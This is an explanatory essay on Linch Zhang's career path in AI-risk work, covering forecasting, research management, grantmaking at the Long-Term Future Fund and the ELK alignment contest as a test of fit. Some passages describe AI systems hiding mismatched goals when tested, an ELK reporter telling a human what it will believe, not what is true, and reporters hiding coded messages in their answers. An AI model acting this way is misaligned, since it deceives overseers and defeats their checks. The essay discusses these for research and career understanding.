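# Linch Zhang on choosing a career to reduce existential risk from AI

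## Who Linch Zhang is and what the career question involves

Linch (Linchuan) Zhang is a researcher, grantmaker and writer in effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. One of Zhang's main concerns is existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently and drastically shrinks what humanity could become. People who want a career reducing this risk can run experiments on AI systems, study policy, manage other researchers, give out grants or write for the public. Zhang has done most of these. He decided against full-time technical research on making AI safe, and he has commented publicly on how to choose a career in the field.

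According to Forethought's *Linch Zhang* page, Zhang is a visiting scholar at the organisation, which researches the arrival of advanced AI. He is also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pays for work on existential risk, and writes The Linchpin, a newsletter on epistemology, economics and evolutionary biology. He was previously a researcher at Rethink Priorities and has worked as a software engineer at Google. Forethought gives no dates for these roles, but other pages give some. He had left Google by June 2020, and Rethink Priorities hired him later that year. On his *Linch Zhang* page at Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, he was reporting to the LTFF's donors some time after March 2024. The newsletter was running by February 2026. That year EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, announced that the fund would close.

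Zhang has never written up these views as a career guide. They come from forum posts and comments he wrote for particular discussions: a question-and-answer thread about forecasting, a job advertisement, and replies to colleagues who disagreed about something else. The context of each remark therefore matters. He wrote the job advertisement to recruit for his own team, and in the forecasting thread he warned readers that it felt weird to be giving life advice in his twenties.

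### From software to forecasting and research

That forecasting thread is the best source for Zhang's early years. *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (Zhang, 2020) lists an undergraduate degree in economics and mathematics, a data science internship at the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods in its early days, and software engineering at Google. He had also organised EA meetups and run the largest utilitarian memes page on Facebook. He had not attended an elite college or majored in computer science, and at Google, as in EA, he felt "very much an immigrant to elite culture".

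He got into new fields by asking people about them. By his own count, he had at least 20 discussions about programming before his first programming job. Before putting serious hours into forecasting, he called two forecasters: Daniel Filan, a moderator at the forecasting site Metaculus, and David Manheim, a "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments).

Zhang started forecasting in early March 2020, as covid-19 spread. Metaculus lets amateurs predict the probability of future events and later scores their predictions, and by the end of June he ranked 11th out of more than 1,000 people on its covid questions. At his busiest, around late April and early May, he was following the disease, policies and data problems in about 20 countries. The hobby had already become semi-professional work. Someone in the thread asked why he had become more involved in forecasting,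 but got no answer there.

Zhang explained that short-range forecasting suited him because the results get checked quickly, and because he found it easier to become really good in a field with few competitors than fairly good in a crowded one. He had become good at the card game Dominion, for example, but had not taken to chess. Covid forecasts two to eight weeks ahead appealed to him more than forecasts about technology over decades, and he let himself move slowly to harder questions. He called his reluctance to jump straight into hard problems "something of a character flaw". He also noted that feedback is much slower in EA research, where projects take months and it can take years to judge them. This temperament fits awkwardly with work on AI risk, where nobody may learn for a long time whether a given piece of work helped.

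In the same year, Rethink Priorities (2020) announced Zhang as a new staff researcher, who had just worked in a covid forecasting group that included researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Rethink Priorities does research to improve the decisions of EA funders and charities. Its 16 staff had spent 72% of their working time that year on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism, the view that improving the far future deserves high priority now. It planned for Zhang to get better at forecasting both the near and distant future.

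His early work at Rethink Priorities was not closely related to AI. The organisation's *Linchuan Zhang* page lists two articles on how forecasting could help the long-term future and one that compares cost studies of cultured meat. By November 2021, Rethink Priorities listed him under "AI governance and strategy" as well as forecasting. AI governance here means research on the rules and decisions that shape how people build and use AI. In a comment after that autumn's hiring round had closed, he wrote that he felt "a bit of intuitive unease about jumping into AI gov immediately". Instead, with his managers' support, he was mostly brainstorming and contacting people about odd ideas. In mid-2020 he had expected to keep looking until he found something to specialise in, "which might be in 6 months or 6 years".

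### Why AI

Zhang set out his reasons for fearing AI most plainly in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026), which he published under the name Linch. He argues that the world's largest technology companies are building systems that will outdo people at almost every task of economic or military importance. Many of these systems will pursue goals of their own accord, because companies and armies will find an AI that runs a factory more useful than one that only gives good advice about it. Developers cannot specify such a system's goals the way a programmer specifies what software does. They train it, shape its behaviour, and hope the shaping holds in situations unlike any it met in training. If it does not hold, the world will contain minds whose goals differ from people's and who are better than people at achieving their goals. Such minds could kill humanity to forestall a threat,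 or as a side effect of some other project. Zhang leaves the timing open (3 years or 30) and does not offer the argument as career advice. He calls AI the most transformative and dangerous technology in human history, which is about the closest the essay comes to ranking it above other risks.

In a thread about an earlier draft, which appears in *All of Linch's Comments + Replies*, Michael St Jules pointed out that people maintain the hardware AI runs on and can shut it down, so trying to wipe them out would be risky for the AI. Another commenter thought the argument's steps conflicted, because nobody will widely deploy agents they can't control, so wide deployment would itself be a sign that developers had mostly solved the problem. The published essay partly answers this by saying that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and hide the signs of a mismatch. A system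 could then pass every check that a buyer cares about and still have the wrong goals. The whole case probably depends on how reassuring good behaviour in testing should be.

### The jobs

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide what to do on Monday morning. The main options look roughly like this:

- Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most spend the day writing code, training and testing models and puzzling over the results; a few work on theory, with pen and paper.
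- Strategy and policy researchers read, interview experts and write reports on what governments, AI companies or funders ought to do.
- Research managers hire people, help them pick projects, comment on drafts and sort out whatever is holding the work up.
- Grantmakers read applications, ask around about the applicants and decide who gets money. They may have to raise it too, as Zhang did for the LTFF.
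- Writers read widely, draft, redraft and argue with their readers, in the hope that the public or other specialists will think more clearly about the problem.

### Fit, marginal value and opportunity cost

Three ideas from economics and careers advice matter alongside importance when choosing from that list. Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work, given their ability, temperament and circumstances. Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds to a field, given those already there. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative a person gives up.

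An invented case shows how they interact. Suppose alignment research as a whole does ten times as much good as grant evaluation. A typical newcomer adds 10 units of good a year in alignment and 6 in grant evaluation. Ana would be half as productive as the typical newcomer in alignment, adding 5 units, and twice as productive in grant evaluation, adding 12. If she goes into alignment because it is the more important field, her opportunity cost is 12 units and the world is 7 units worse off than it could have been. Now suppose the fund hires three good evaluators before she applies, leaving her only the applications they had no time for, so that her contribution there drops from 12 units to 4. Her talents and the importance of alignment haven't changed, but alignment is now her best job by one unit.

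Zhang was already thinking along these lines in 2020. When asked whether forecasting was a good use of a top forecaster's time, he said it plausibly was, but that the supply of skilled forecasters exceeded the demand for them. He left the American election to the forecasting site 538, which he thought was handling it well enough. He stayed out of investing partly because so many others were already looking for mistakes in market prices.

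The following year he tried to estimate the dollar value of a researcher's work. In the comments under Zhang's *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!* (2021), someone from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small research group, asked how much more good they would do by moving to Rethink Priorities. Zhang started from how much funders spend and guessed how much a researcher's work improves funders' decisions. His estimates ranged from around half a million to nearly ten million dollars per researcher per year, with a median of one to two million.

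He then checked the range against EA's total spending, which was about $400 million a year. Rethink Priorities had recently employed about 12 full-time researchers. At $8 million each, they would account for roughly a quarter of the value of everything EA spent, which he found hard to believe. A share of 1.5%, or $500,000 each, seemed easier to defend. After adjusting for replaceability (someone else might do the job nearly as well) and for the benefits of joining a growing organisation early, he estimated that a year of junior research would be worth as much as about $2.2 million of growth in EA's capital.

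The number is uncertain, as Zhang himself said, and he had vacancies to fill when he gave it. He put the chance that the organisation's work did net harm at above 5%. His colleague Michael Aird objected that adding a dollar to EA's funds and directing an existing dollar to a better use can differ a lot in value. Zhang agreed that the two were different, and said he usually counted good direction as improving the value of the money involved by perhaps 20% to 50%. He also told the person asking, more usefully, that direct impact probably mattered less at their stage than motivation and career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that a person carries into later jobs.

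In the November 2021 thread by staff at Rethink Priorities, Zhang argued that EA should welcome many more organisations like his own, until adding more was no longer such good value. He suspected that a lot of the research EA needed "just isn't that hard", so less skilled people could do it and free more skilled people for more important work. Aird replied that Zhang probably meant work that the more skilled people were more uniquely suited to, rather than more important work. Plenty of easy tasks are important and still undone. The correction seems right, and it matters for anyone choosing a career because people tend to treat the hardest job as the most valuable one.

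By late 2021, Zhang was reasonably confident that he could match people with doctorates from top universities at the kind of research Rethink Priorities did, but he thought he could not match them in academia. Both places may require much the same skill, but they reward different things.

Technical alignment was a harder decision for someone with his background. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, has told software engineers that cutting-edge AI safety research needs more of them, and Zhang, a former Google engineer, seems to be the kind of reader it had in mind. In 2020 he had advised people to take such recommendations seriously but make the decision themselves, because "you are a domain expert in being you". When someone raised technical alignment in a private message during the 2021 hiring round, he answered that it made a lot of sense for some people, and that Rethink Priorities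 was not the best place for it. Early in 2022, a prize contest on an alignment problem called ELK gave people a way to find out, with little commitment, whether it made sense for them.

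## Technical alignment research and the ELK test, 2022

Trevor Levin (2022) argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that far more people should try the field. In a short comment on 1 July, Zhang gave his plainest account of why he does not do technical alignment research, saying he had "bounced off" it a few times. He usually attributed this to having "high but insufficiently high mathematical ability", but he was open to the idea that the real obstacle was his very poor spatial reasoning (he regularly gets lost in places he has lived in for years). He gave no probability for either explanation and did not say what he had tried, or when.

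Zhang seems to have made several attempts at technical work that didn't work out, rather than to have decided against it. In his comment, he doesn't argue that technical work matters less than other work or compare it with the jobs he did instead. He judges only his own fit, and leaves open how much mathematical ability is enough and how anyone could find out without giving up years. The ELK contest, which had closed that February, was about the quickest way to find out that anyone had come up with. In an appendix to Levin's post, Aaron Scher suggested that anyone curious about the field start by spending at least six hours looking for a solution to the ELK problem. If those were among the worst six hours of their week, he wrote, the work might not be for them.

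### The diamond in the vault

ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human judge would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem when it was a year old and had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) recommended the contest to a wide audience and retold ARC's standard illustration of the problem, a diamond in a vault.

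An AI runs the vault's sensors and traps. Many of its possible plans for stopping a burglar are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by its result. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People rate the forecasts, and the system looks for plans whose forecasts they would rate highly. A plan can get a high rating either by keeping the diamond on its pedestal or by feeding the camera a picture of a diamond on a pedestal, because the footage is the same. But a predictor that correctly forecasts footage from a hacked camera must in some sense contain the information that the camera is hacked, since the forecast depends on it.

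To get that information, the owner adds a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owner trains it on simple burglaries, where people can see everything that happened and mark its answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, works out what happened from the predictor's state and reports it. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers on simple burglaries, because the person is right. If the person sometimes marks an answer wrongly, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. The two reporters give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is the one situation the owner built the reporter for. In that case,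 the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

More training examples of the same kind can't distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator. Developers can add a penalty for complicated or slow reporters, but this may make things worse. If the predictor's model of the world is so vast and alien that translating it into human terms takes far more computation than imitating a person, the penalty favours the simulator. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the honest reporter even in this worst case, though it did not claim that real systems would turn out this badly.

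### Proposals, counterexamples and prizes

ARC works on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible scenario in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. One such scenario is enough to reject the proposal, without running an experiment.

In one family of contest entries, the builder proposes to penalise any reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes. In the example, a burglar raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and does it faster on each attempt. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Very little about the world changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the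 human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". The breaker replies that the predictor might represent the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply and the reporter would be penalised.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* allowed an entry to win without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample on ARC's list. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI could use its answers. A dishonest reporter can earn that reward by hiding a code in its phrasing, and ARC gave entries with this flaw an honourable mention at best. Other entrants restricted the phrasing and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat those proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody can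 check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded those entries prizes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. None won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an especially promising idea. Most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had already considered. When asked afterwards how the work was going, Xu thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case.

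### Thirty hours as a test of fit

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Xu gave a rough benchmark for people with a technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, who had never engaged with alignment. If they spent about ten hours on ARC's report, ten more clearing up confusions and another ten looking for a proposal, and came up with a decent one, he would consider them a "pretty good fit" for alignment research. He said someone who had already thought about alignment a lot should need two to eight hours, and he expected many working researchers to need less than one. Rohin Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, reported spending about five hours reading and then one hour producing a proposal and a counterexample to it.

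Xu added that success on the benchmark suggests that someone might be a good researcher, but he was not saying that every good researcher would succeed. If success is evidence of fit, failure must be at least slight evidence against it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the people who try would make good researchers, and that half of those would find a decent proposal in thirty hours, compared with 10% of everyone else. A person who succeeds then has a 56% chance of being a good researcher, and a person who fails has a 12% chance, down from 20%. On numbers like these, a success should change someone's plans much more than a failure should.

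Ajeya Cotra, who had co-written ARC's report, thought that if she started with the finished report, she would need about ten hours to read it and get the seed of an idea, and ten more to turn the idea into a proposal. She gave herself a 50% chance of winning $5,000, which works out to an expected $125 an hour before counting the chance of a larger prize. She had studied computer science but described herself as "semi-technical" because her daily work was mostly writing. A newcomer should still expect worse odds than hers, since she had spent about 100 hours on the report and often talked to Christiano.

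Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, took a week off work to try the ELK test. He had done some machine learning but no technical safety research. He came up with a proposal that survived the counterexamples ARC had listed for its type, but a closely analogous counterexample broke it. Beforehand, he would have given himself about a one in three chance of getting that far. He didn't think he had brought humanity noticeably closer to solving alignment, but he got a sense of what a junior safety researcher's work is like. He got most of that in the first three days and was unsure whether the last day or two had been worth it.

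Karnofsky's result is the most surprising, because he had almost no formal technical education. He had, however, talked about AI safety at length with Christiano and others, and he spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, some of it on walks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists him as someone who would have won $15,000 had he not been on the center's board. He was not excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, and had mainly wanted to understand the problem. So neither lacking a technical degree nor doing well at ELK is enough to decide whether someone is suited to technical alignment research.

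Some people stop before they can learn anything from the test. A machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience commented on Karnofsky's post that they had thought of two strategies within two hours. The strategies seemed so easy that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and didn't want to waste ARC's time. Cotra and Xu both asked to see the strategies. ARC warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, and that its judges had been slightly stricter in one half of the contest than in the other.

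ELK tests theoretical work, which only a few alignment researchers do. Scher notes in an appendix that some people don't get into ELK and then find other parts of the field fascinating. A lack of progress can also be a sign of good judgement. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a later essay, describes two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on a different approach and gets some toy results. A prize committee would probably prefer Bob, even though, according to the essay, he is wrong to feel he is making progress.

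ELK was a very good way to test quickly whether someone enjoys alignment theory, and West's three days seem about the right amount of time to spend on it. But it was a weak test of whether someone should work in technical alignment at all, especially for people who failed it.

### Should most people try?

Levin wanted people to go well beyond six hours. He was working that summer at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, and planned a career in governance himself. His argument has three premises:

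1. Nobody knows whether they could be very good at a kind of work until they try it. People who are good at policy or philosophy tend to be good at reasoning in general, so they have some chance of being good at alignment.
2. Careers differ enormously in how much good they do. It therefore makes sense to rank them by how much good you would do if you turned out to be very good at them, and to work down from the top, crossing a career off only on good evidence.
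3. Technical alignment research is at the top. AI could become extremely powerful, only 100 to 200 people were working full-time on making it safe, and other work on AI risk pays off only if technical researchers eventually solve the problem.

He concluded that most people in effective altruism who were early in their careers should try the field for a few months, for example by taking a course or writing clear summaries of other people's research. They could stop once they had good first-hand evidence that it didn't suit them. He was about 90% confident that more people should be planning careers in the field, and about 70% confident that more than half should try it. Zhang had already met this standard, since he had tried the field more than once and gained first-hand evidence.

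The lower figure reflected a dispute about talent. Some people in the field thought alignment needed a handful of geniuses on the level of John von Neumann, and that the merely brilliant would get in the way. Others, including people at Redwood Research and Anthropic, thought such people could do a lot of useful engineering and experiments. Zhang's "high but insufficiently high" is a judgement about both himself and the bar for useful alignment work, which experts disagreed about in 2022.

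Levin did suggest that people who had studied reasonably hard for the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and still scored below 700 (roughly the 90th percentile) should probably skip the attempt. He originally described the ability needed as being a "shape rotator", internet slang for someone with a mathematical cast of mind. Zhang objected that the phrase treats mathematical skill and spatial reasoning as the same thing. This didn't match his experience, and he doubted that research on mental testing supported it. Lukas Finnveden added that among people he knew, the very mathematical were more likely than others to be unable to form mental images, so the label could put off excellent candidates. Levin changed the word to "quantitative". The correction was small, but the argument depends on people not ruling themselves out for bad reasons, such as not fitting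 the original label.

Zhang's other reply bears on the third premise. A reader had heard that more than 800 people had applied for 40 places on a Redwood training course, and wondered whether alignment still needed newcomers. Zhang answered on 3 July that so few people were doing longtermist work that "basically every problem will look understaffed, relative to the scale of the problem". If so, a shortage of people in alignment doesn't by itself show that a newcomer should work on it, because they would also need to know whether the shortage was worse there than in the alternatives.

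A commenter called Locke, who had worked in policy for several years, quoted Zhang's remark the same day. Locke guessed that a few dozen people at most were doing good applied work on AI policy, and was not convinced that someone able to do either job should become the 200th alignment researcher rather than the 25th policy researcher. Levin had argued in terms of the percentage that a person adds to a field. The 200th researcher makes alignment about 0.5% bigger, while the 25th makes applied policy about 4% bigger. By that measure, alignment as a whole would have to be worth more than eight times as much as policy for the technical job to be the better choice. Locke was not very confident in the figure of 25, but would have been highly sceptical of any list of more than 75 people. At 75, alignment would need to be worth only about two and a half times as much.

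Locke also attacked the claim that everything depends on a technical solution. Even if researchers found one, governments might have to make companies adopt it, and in nuclear safety it had taken decades for available fixes to be used. Levin repeated a policy sceptic's view that people at the leading AI companies don't want to die, so they would gladly adopt a proven solution. Locke thought this was possible but naive to rely on, because it assumed that everyone would recognise the danger and trust the fix, and that no war or race would tempt a government to skip it. Levin conceded that he had probably relied too heavily on the sceptic's view. I think the original argument lost most of its force here, because policy's dependence on alignment was no longer enough reason to rank it lower.

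Levin had estimated that delaying a policy career by a year reduces its lifetime impact by 10% to 20%, assuming that transformative AI arrives in about 20 years and that four promotions in that time each triple a person's influence. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the arrival date is uncertain, and that if AI comes late, a person's most productive years still count. He assumed a 5% chance of AI each year and productivity growing 30% a year up to a hundredfold, and calculated a loss of 6.6%. When he lowered the yearly chance to 2% for the first decade and raised it to 7% after that, the loss was about 8%. A year of exploring is therefore worth it if it makes someone about 7% more productive afterwards, or leads them to a path that is 7% better, which Todd thought might be pretty achievable. A three-month trial would reduce lifetime impact by something like 2%,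 a small loss for ruling a career in or out.

In May 2023 Levin withdrew his conclusion. He now thought that most people starting out should go into AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit with something else. Governance now seemed more tractable to him, and alignment less so. He kept the method of starting with the most important work and leaving it only for good reasons. Another commenter asked whether such a large reversal within a year was a reason to spread people across many kinds of work. Levin replied that anyone who had followed his original advice would still have spent the time better than on almost anything except AI governance. That may be true, but rankings change faster than people can change careers, and a rule that sends most people to the top-ranked work will send them somewhere else each time the ranking changes.

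## Managing researchers and making grants, 2022 to 2026

In mid-January 2022, Zhang became a part-time guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where he helped decide which projects to fund. Around the same time, he took charge of a new research team at Rethink Priorities.

### Leading a team

The team worked on existential risk in general, and in 2023 it took the name Existential Security Team. According to Rethink Priorities (2023), it spent much of its first year looking for "megaprojects", ideas for reducing existential risk that could use very large sums of money and many people. Staff ranked the ideas by how much they would reduce the risk, by their cost, feasibility and potential harm, and by whether Rethink Priorities was well placed to help. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to this kind of work,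 so megaprojects no longer made much sense. The team spent the winter rethinking its strategy and settled on helping founders start new projects of any size. From mid-May 2023, Ben Snodin and three colleagues carried out this plan while Zhang did separate research on high-level strategic questions.

A reader asked Zhang why he had switched. He replied that he had never really wanted to be a manager. He had taken the job because he thought EA was short of management capacity and the new team could do important work, and he still believed both. But he didn't think he was an unusually good fit for management, and he said it "certainly did not make me happy". Health problems and other personal matters had also left him less time for the team. He and his colleagues decided he would do more good in work that needed fewer hours and less consistency.

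Zhang took the job because the community lacked managers, and left it for work he could do well and keep doing. Both decisions can be right. When nobody else is available, even a middling manager may be very valuable, because the alternative is no team. But the shortage is a poor guide to how long that person should stay, because it may last for years while they give up work that suits them better. By 2023 Zhang's team existed and other people could carry it on, so he was adding less by staying than he had by starting it.

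### How an application became a grant

In theory, the LTFF better suited someone who couldn't promise regular hours. Its departing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) that managers generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week on top of their main jobs. Anyone could apply at any time.

Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explained how the Long-Term Future Fund chooses grants in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). One fund manager, the principal investigator, assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much money is available. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 a shortage of donations had raised it to 2.9.

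The post includes fictional grants based on real applications. In one, a gifted graduate with a master's degree in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. If three managers gave it scores of 3, 2.6 and 2.5 (invented here for illustration), the average would be 2.7. With that average, the same project would be funded in June but turned down in August.

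A donor could have saved the grant with $25,000, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, was adding two dollars for every dollar the public gave to the LTFF. But as Zhang told donors on Manifund, the match could multiply a gift's impact by much less than three, because the matching money came out of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent on similar causes. If its other grants did half as much good per dollar as the LTFF's, its $50,000 would have done as much good elsewhere as $25,000 given to the LTFF. The donor's $25,000 would then add as much good as an unmatched gift of $50,000.

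Many applications near the threshold came from people trying to start a career. In a typical case Zhang described, a student or recent graduate of a top university wants 6 to 12 months' pay for independent research, and their mentor is keen on the project but the fund managers are not. One of his colleagues noted that the main benefit of such a grant was the chance that the applicant would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. The fund was paying for much the same kind of trial that Levin had urged people to make. By November 2024, the competition looked stiffer, since most of the fictional borderline applicants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* had already published research or run sizeable programmes.

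The fund grew much faster than its staff. Bergal reported 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, there were 878 applications and 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. In 2023, someone at the fund estimated that this work took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, that comes to less than three and a half hours per application for all work, including meetings. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but the mean was 54 days because a few people waited a very long time.

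### What the work is like

Zhang had been working as a grantmaker for about four months when he wrote *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*. He credited most of the lessons to more senior grantmakers. Zhang (2022) argued that the best grants do far more good than those near the threshold, and that grantmakers can often identify them in advance, so agonising over a borderline case is usually a waste of time. Most such cases are borderline because little is at stake, and further investigation rarely changes the decision. The exceptions are projects that could do either great good or great harm, which deserve a careful look.

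The time is better spent finding excellent projects, persuading people to start them and helping the best grantees. Four years later, Stein-Perlman (2026) gave new grantmakers the same advice in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*.

Zhang also found that evaluating grants made less direct difference than he had expected, because if he failed to fund an excellent project, another funder probably would. But approving such a project himself saved applicants and other funders time, which he thought was valuable enough to make up for most of the shortfall. He therefore thought that counting the full value of every approved grant was more accurate than counting only the projects that would have gone unfunded without him. Grantmakers can also make a direct difference by encouraging unusually capable people on the edges of EA to take on projects.

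The worst part for Zhang was giving applicants so little feedback. He enjoyed giving it, but concluded that detailed comments were rarely worth the time, especially for people he had turned down. One reader had spent about 50 hours on proposals that EA funders rejected around four times without explanation. Others suggested a list of common reasons or a few boxes to tick, but someone replied that even a short reason can make an applicant angry and takes time to word carefully. Serious proposals were usually rejected because the person didn't suit the project. That is awkward to tell an applicant, but it may be the most useful thing to learn for someone trying to find out where they fit.

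Making grants also complicated friendships, because the field is so small that the manager who knows most about an applicant is often a friend or colleague. Zhang at first withdrew from decisions where he had even a slight conflict of interest, but found that this left them to people who knew less. He later withdrew mainly from decisions involving partners, employers, housemates and close friends, and tried not to become too friendly with grantees.

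Zhang suggested that people can try grantmaking without a job at a fund by finding a promising project, convincing someone good to take it on and putting that person in touch with a funder. When the question came up again in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Lauro Langosco, a guest manager, recommended doing useful work on existential risk directly. Zhang added that it helps to practise explaining one's reasoning, to know a field broadly as well as deeply, and to develop high integrity before it is tested on the job.

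He was modest about what a rejection from the LTFF meant, telling applicants, "I'm just one guy." He thought those who were still excited about their projects should continue in their own time or look for other funders. They could also earn money and donate it. He asked them not to work on making AI more capable at a leading AI company, though he was far from certain that such work brings catastrophe closer.

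### Projects that other funders have turned down

In 2023, Zhang warned funders new to the field about adverse selection. If a fairly well-known project is still looking for money, there is a good chance somebody has already examined it and found a problem. A new funder may never hear about the problem, because other funders may have learned of it in confidence or may not want to humiliate an applicant in public.

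*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes disguised cases. An academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another applicant had already received a research grant, produced nothing and never explained why. In other cases, Zhang found credible evidence of faked data or plagiarism. Several donors told one of his colleagues that they had funded projects because they were sure the LTFF would fund them too, but more slowly. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

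Zhang also gave an example of how harmful too much caution can be. While he was looking into some minor worries about an applicant, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

A commenter from Manifund doubted that funders should worry much about bad grants. Suppose that of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all yields 600 units of good, while a fund that tries to pick only the ten best may well miss the one good project. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm, and careful checks matter a lot. The commenter guessed that the first case is closer to the truth. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a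 bad grant in this field might pay someone to spread dangerous information. The right amount of checking depends on how often such harm happens, and nobody had figures for that.

### The search for a chair

By September 2023, a few months after leaving management, Zhang was spending about 95% of his working time on EA Funds. People had talked about replacing the LTFF with something better ever since he joined. He decided to help fix it partly because he had become more pessimistic that anyone would replace it.

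The fund also needed a new chair because EA Funds wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy, where Bergal also worked. In the September thread, Zhang wrote that he thought the most important qualities in her successor were reliability, good judgement and deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment. He thought the chair needn't be a top scientist but should be good enough at the science to follow it quickly and broadly. He considered himself an okay fit, though his technical understanding wasn't deep enough to make him an amazing one. He ruled himself out mainly because, judging by his record, he wasn't reliable enough, for health and other reasons.

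The advertisement appeared in October under the Long-Term Future Fund's name, but Zhang seems to have written it, since parts of it are in the first person ("I (Linch)") and he answered questions about it. He wanted a chair to set the fund's strategy, raise money, manage the other grantmakers and evaluate grants, for $120,000 to $240,000 a year. He estimated that a good chair could add $500,000 to $5 million of value annually. That range overlaps heavily with the one he had given two years earlier for a researcher at Rethink Priorities, so by his estimates neither job is clearly better, and the choice could easily depend on personal fit.

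Zhang also sketched a typical day for a full-time chair of the fund, which he called very hypothetical because the fund had never had one. The chair spends two hours on a proposed new scoring method without reaching a conclusion, then takes over an urgent application because the investigator is on holiday. After lunch, the chair meets with the grantmakers, then handles email and votes on other grants. Late in the afternoon, a whistleblower calls about a grantee. At 10:30 p.m., the chair explains by phone to a donor in Eastern Europe that the fund can't reserve her gift for AI governance.

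According to the advertisement, people who dread meetings or hate disappointing others would probably do the job badly, as would anyone in the bottom 30% for conscientiousness on a standard personality test. Levin objected that people answer such tests by comparing themselves with those around them. He had scored in the third percentile himself while holding a grantmaking job. Zhang said this was a good point and that he had been describing a problem of his own, since he was often late for meetings, including two that day. Two years later, a reader guessed from the fund's website that it had never hired a chair.

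### Part-time experts or full-time staff

In 2026, the LTFF's managers stepped back and the fund closed. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the reasons as one person, apparently Parikh, saw them. He warned that other managers might disagree with parts of it, and Zhang has not endorsed its arguments.

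Employees of AI companies may soon give away billions of dollars, and many people in the field are calling for more grantmakers to distribute it. Parikh thinks the field is shorter of people who notice important things that others underrate and then act on them, and he doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck. He considers full-time grantmaking a poor way to become such a person. Grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they seldom understand any area deeply unless they bring years of experience. Without that understanding, it is hard to be confident in a promising but low-status idea. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

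Parikh also had more practical reasons. He and his colleagues had found other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants that excited him most were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and he noticed that this was influencing what he was willing to consider.

Bergal's experience suggests that relying on part-time experts is difficult. She had struggled to hire managers in technical alignment because good researchers wanted to get on with their research, and she wasn't convinced that they should do otherwise. Those who joined found it hard to keep track of deadlines. A former manager, commenting on her post, wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. This person wrote that busy managers relied on their own networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money, and ambitious new organisations tended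 to lose out. If that is right, the LTFF's experts were missing some of the overlooked opportunities that Parikh most wanted to find.

Bergal answered that less capable managers had made her job harder. They sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought were very good, or missed a serious drawback. She couldn't rely on their summaries, so she ended up reading the applications herself.

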